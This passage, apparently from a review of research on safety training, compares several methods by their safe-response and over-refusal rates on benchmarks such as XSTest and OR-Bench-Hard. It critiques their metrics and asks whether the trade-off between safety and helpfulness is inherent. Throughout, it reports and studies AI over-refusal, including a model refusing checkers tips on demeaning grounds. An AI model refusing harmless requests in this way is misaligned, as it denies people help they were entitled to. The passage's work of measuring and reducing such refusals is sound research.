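| Method and model | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaAlign, Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4% → 93.6% | CoCoNot: 88.9% → 91.3% |
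| AlphaAlign, Llama 3.2 3B | 86.0% → 97.6% | CoCoNot: 88.9% → 91.3% |
| AlphaAlign, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% → 99.7% | CoCoNot: 96.3% → 93.1% |
| Adaptive safe context, Qwen3-4B | 65.7% → 98.9% | XSTest: 96.8% → 92.4%; OR-Bench-Hard: 80.2% → 94.0% |
| Adaptive safe context, Qwen3-8B | 68.9% → 99.0% | XSTest: 96.8% → 94.4%; OR-Bench-Hard: 84.9% → 94.8% |
| Adaptive safe context, Qwen3-14B | 73.8% → 98.6% | XSTest: 96.4% → 92.8%; OR-Bench-Hard: 84.4% → 92.7% |
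| Separate scoring, DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3-8B | 79.8% → 95.4% | XSTest: 66.5% → 88.0%; OR-Bench-Hard: 67.6% → 91.2% |
| Separate scoring, DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 64.0% → 95.0% | XSTest: 92.7% → 93.8%; OR-Bench-Hard: 97.8% → 96.8% |

All of the models became much safer, and several also became more willing to answer harmless prompts. AlphaAlign helped the two 3-billion-parameter models, which had more over-refusal to correct, but it nearly doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's errors on CoCoNot. Zhang and colleagues say their method breaks the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but that result doesn't support such a strong claim.

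Adaptive safe context learning improved OR-Bench-Hard scores but made XSTest scores worse at every size. Wang and colleagues trained on prompts from the same larger OR-Bench collection that the hard subset is drawn from, so XSTest is the more independent test. The safety figures should also be read with some caution, because the same guard model supplied the training reward and judged the results.

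Zhou and colleagues compared their method with RECAP, an earlier one that rewards only safe final answers on harmful prompts. In the smaller model, separate scoring led to far more helpful answers on OR-Bench-Hard (91.2% compared with 67.0%) but slightly fewer safe answers to harmful prompts (95.4% compared with 98.8%). In the larger model, RECAP did better on both. Scoring the reasoning made the reasoning safer in both models, but its effect on over-refusal was inconsistent. (Their XSTest scores mostly fit a total of 450 prompts, which suggests that they included the 200 prompts that deserve a refusal. If so, the scores don't measure over-refusal alone.)

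#### Rewarding attention to the harmful reading

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, take almost the opposite approach to reasoning. They argue that models often refuse because they don't think about a suspicious request for long enough to work out what it means. On harmful prompts, training rewards their 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, for examining the harmful reading in its reasoning, and separately for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, it rewards helpfulness. The aim is for the model to compare possible readings and refuse only when the harmful one is right.

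Combining the rewards for the reasoning and the answer into a single number made the reasoning steadily more harmful, even on ordinary requests, and made answers to those requests less helpful. Kim and Kumar solved this by applying each reward only to the part of the response it was meant to change.

The safety tests used two kinds of automated attack, and the over-refusal tests measured how often the model answered harmless prompts from XSTest and two other collections. SEAR reached a combined score of 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a version that, on harmful prompts, earned reward only for safe answers. Both versions used the same training data and the same reward for harmless prompts, so the comparison supports scoring the reasoning too. SEAR also scored slightly higher than an earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters, which reached 0.909.

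The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared scores. For a given average, it is higher when the two scores are further apart. A model that refused everything would score 1 for safety and 0 for answering, yet its combined score would be 0.71. The gain from 0.892 to 0.930 therefore doesn't show how much over-refusal fell.

Zhou and colleagues reward a model for recognising harm as early as possible, while Kim and Kumar reward it for exploring the harmful reading of a prompt first. Each group reports less over-refusal in at least one model. Neither study establishes what good safety reasoning looks like, but in all four projects the model earns reward for helping with harmless prompts.

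### Is the trade-off inherent?

Xue and colleagues think that safety training involves an inherent tension between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. When they made their harmless examples less similar to the harmful training prompts, the model refused 55% of everyday prompts, up from 21%, and answered 3.5% of harmful SorryBench prompts, down from 8.0%. When they made the examples even less similar, both figures rose slightly, to 60% and 4.2%, so the model refused more everyday prompts without becoming safer.

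Kim and Kumar blame the trade-off on poor judgement of ambiguous requests. Their evidence is indirect, because they studied how existing models reason about 1,000 plainly harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues give a clearer example. They asked two models how to beat one's wife at checkers. The model trained on STAR-1, a dataset of worked-out safety reasoning, refused on the grounds that winning might demean her. The model trained with adaptive safe context learning considered the safety rules, concluded that they didn't apply and gave some tips, which posed no safety risk.

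Both views can be correct, because a model can become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With a one-sentence reminder, Qwen3-14B gave safe responses to 88.7% of harmful prompts and refused an average of 14.4% of harmless prompts across five tests. Fine-tuning it on STAR-1, including all the harmless examples in that dataset, produced almost the same figures, 88.5% and 15.0%, so the fine-tuning seems to have done little beyond making the model more cautious.

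Adaptive safe context learning did better, with 98.6% safe responses and 5.8% refusals. Without OR-Bench-Hard, which is linked to the training data, the average refusal rate on the other four tests was 3.5% for the original model, 6.3% with the reminder and 5.5% after training. The trained model was safer than the one with the reminder and refused fewer harmless prompts, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between safety and over-refusal. However, it still refused more harmless prompts than the original model.

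Better judgement can't remove the trade-off when honest and malicious users send the same words and the model has no other information that distinguishes them. Suppose 100 people ask for a stranger's home address, 99 of them have a good reason, and one is a stalker. If each honest user gains 1 from the answer and the stalker does harm worth 50, answering everyone has a net benefit of 49. If the harm is worth 200, answering everyone has a net loss of 101, and the developer does better to refuse all 100, including the 99 honest users.

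In many privacy requests, by contrast, the assistant can see whose data it has and who will receive them. When it fills in the tenant's housing benefit form, her file and the council's questions are enough to show that her bank balance belongs there. Leaving it out is a mistake that training could correct.
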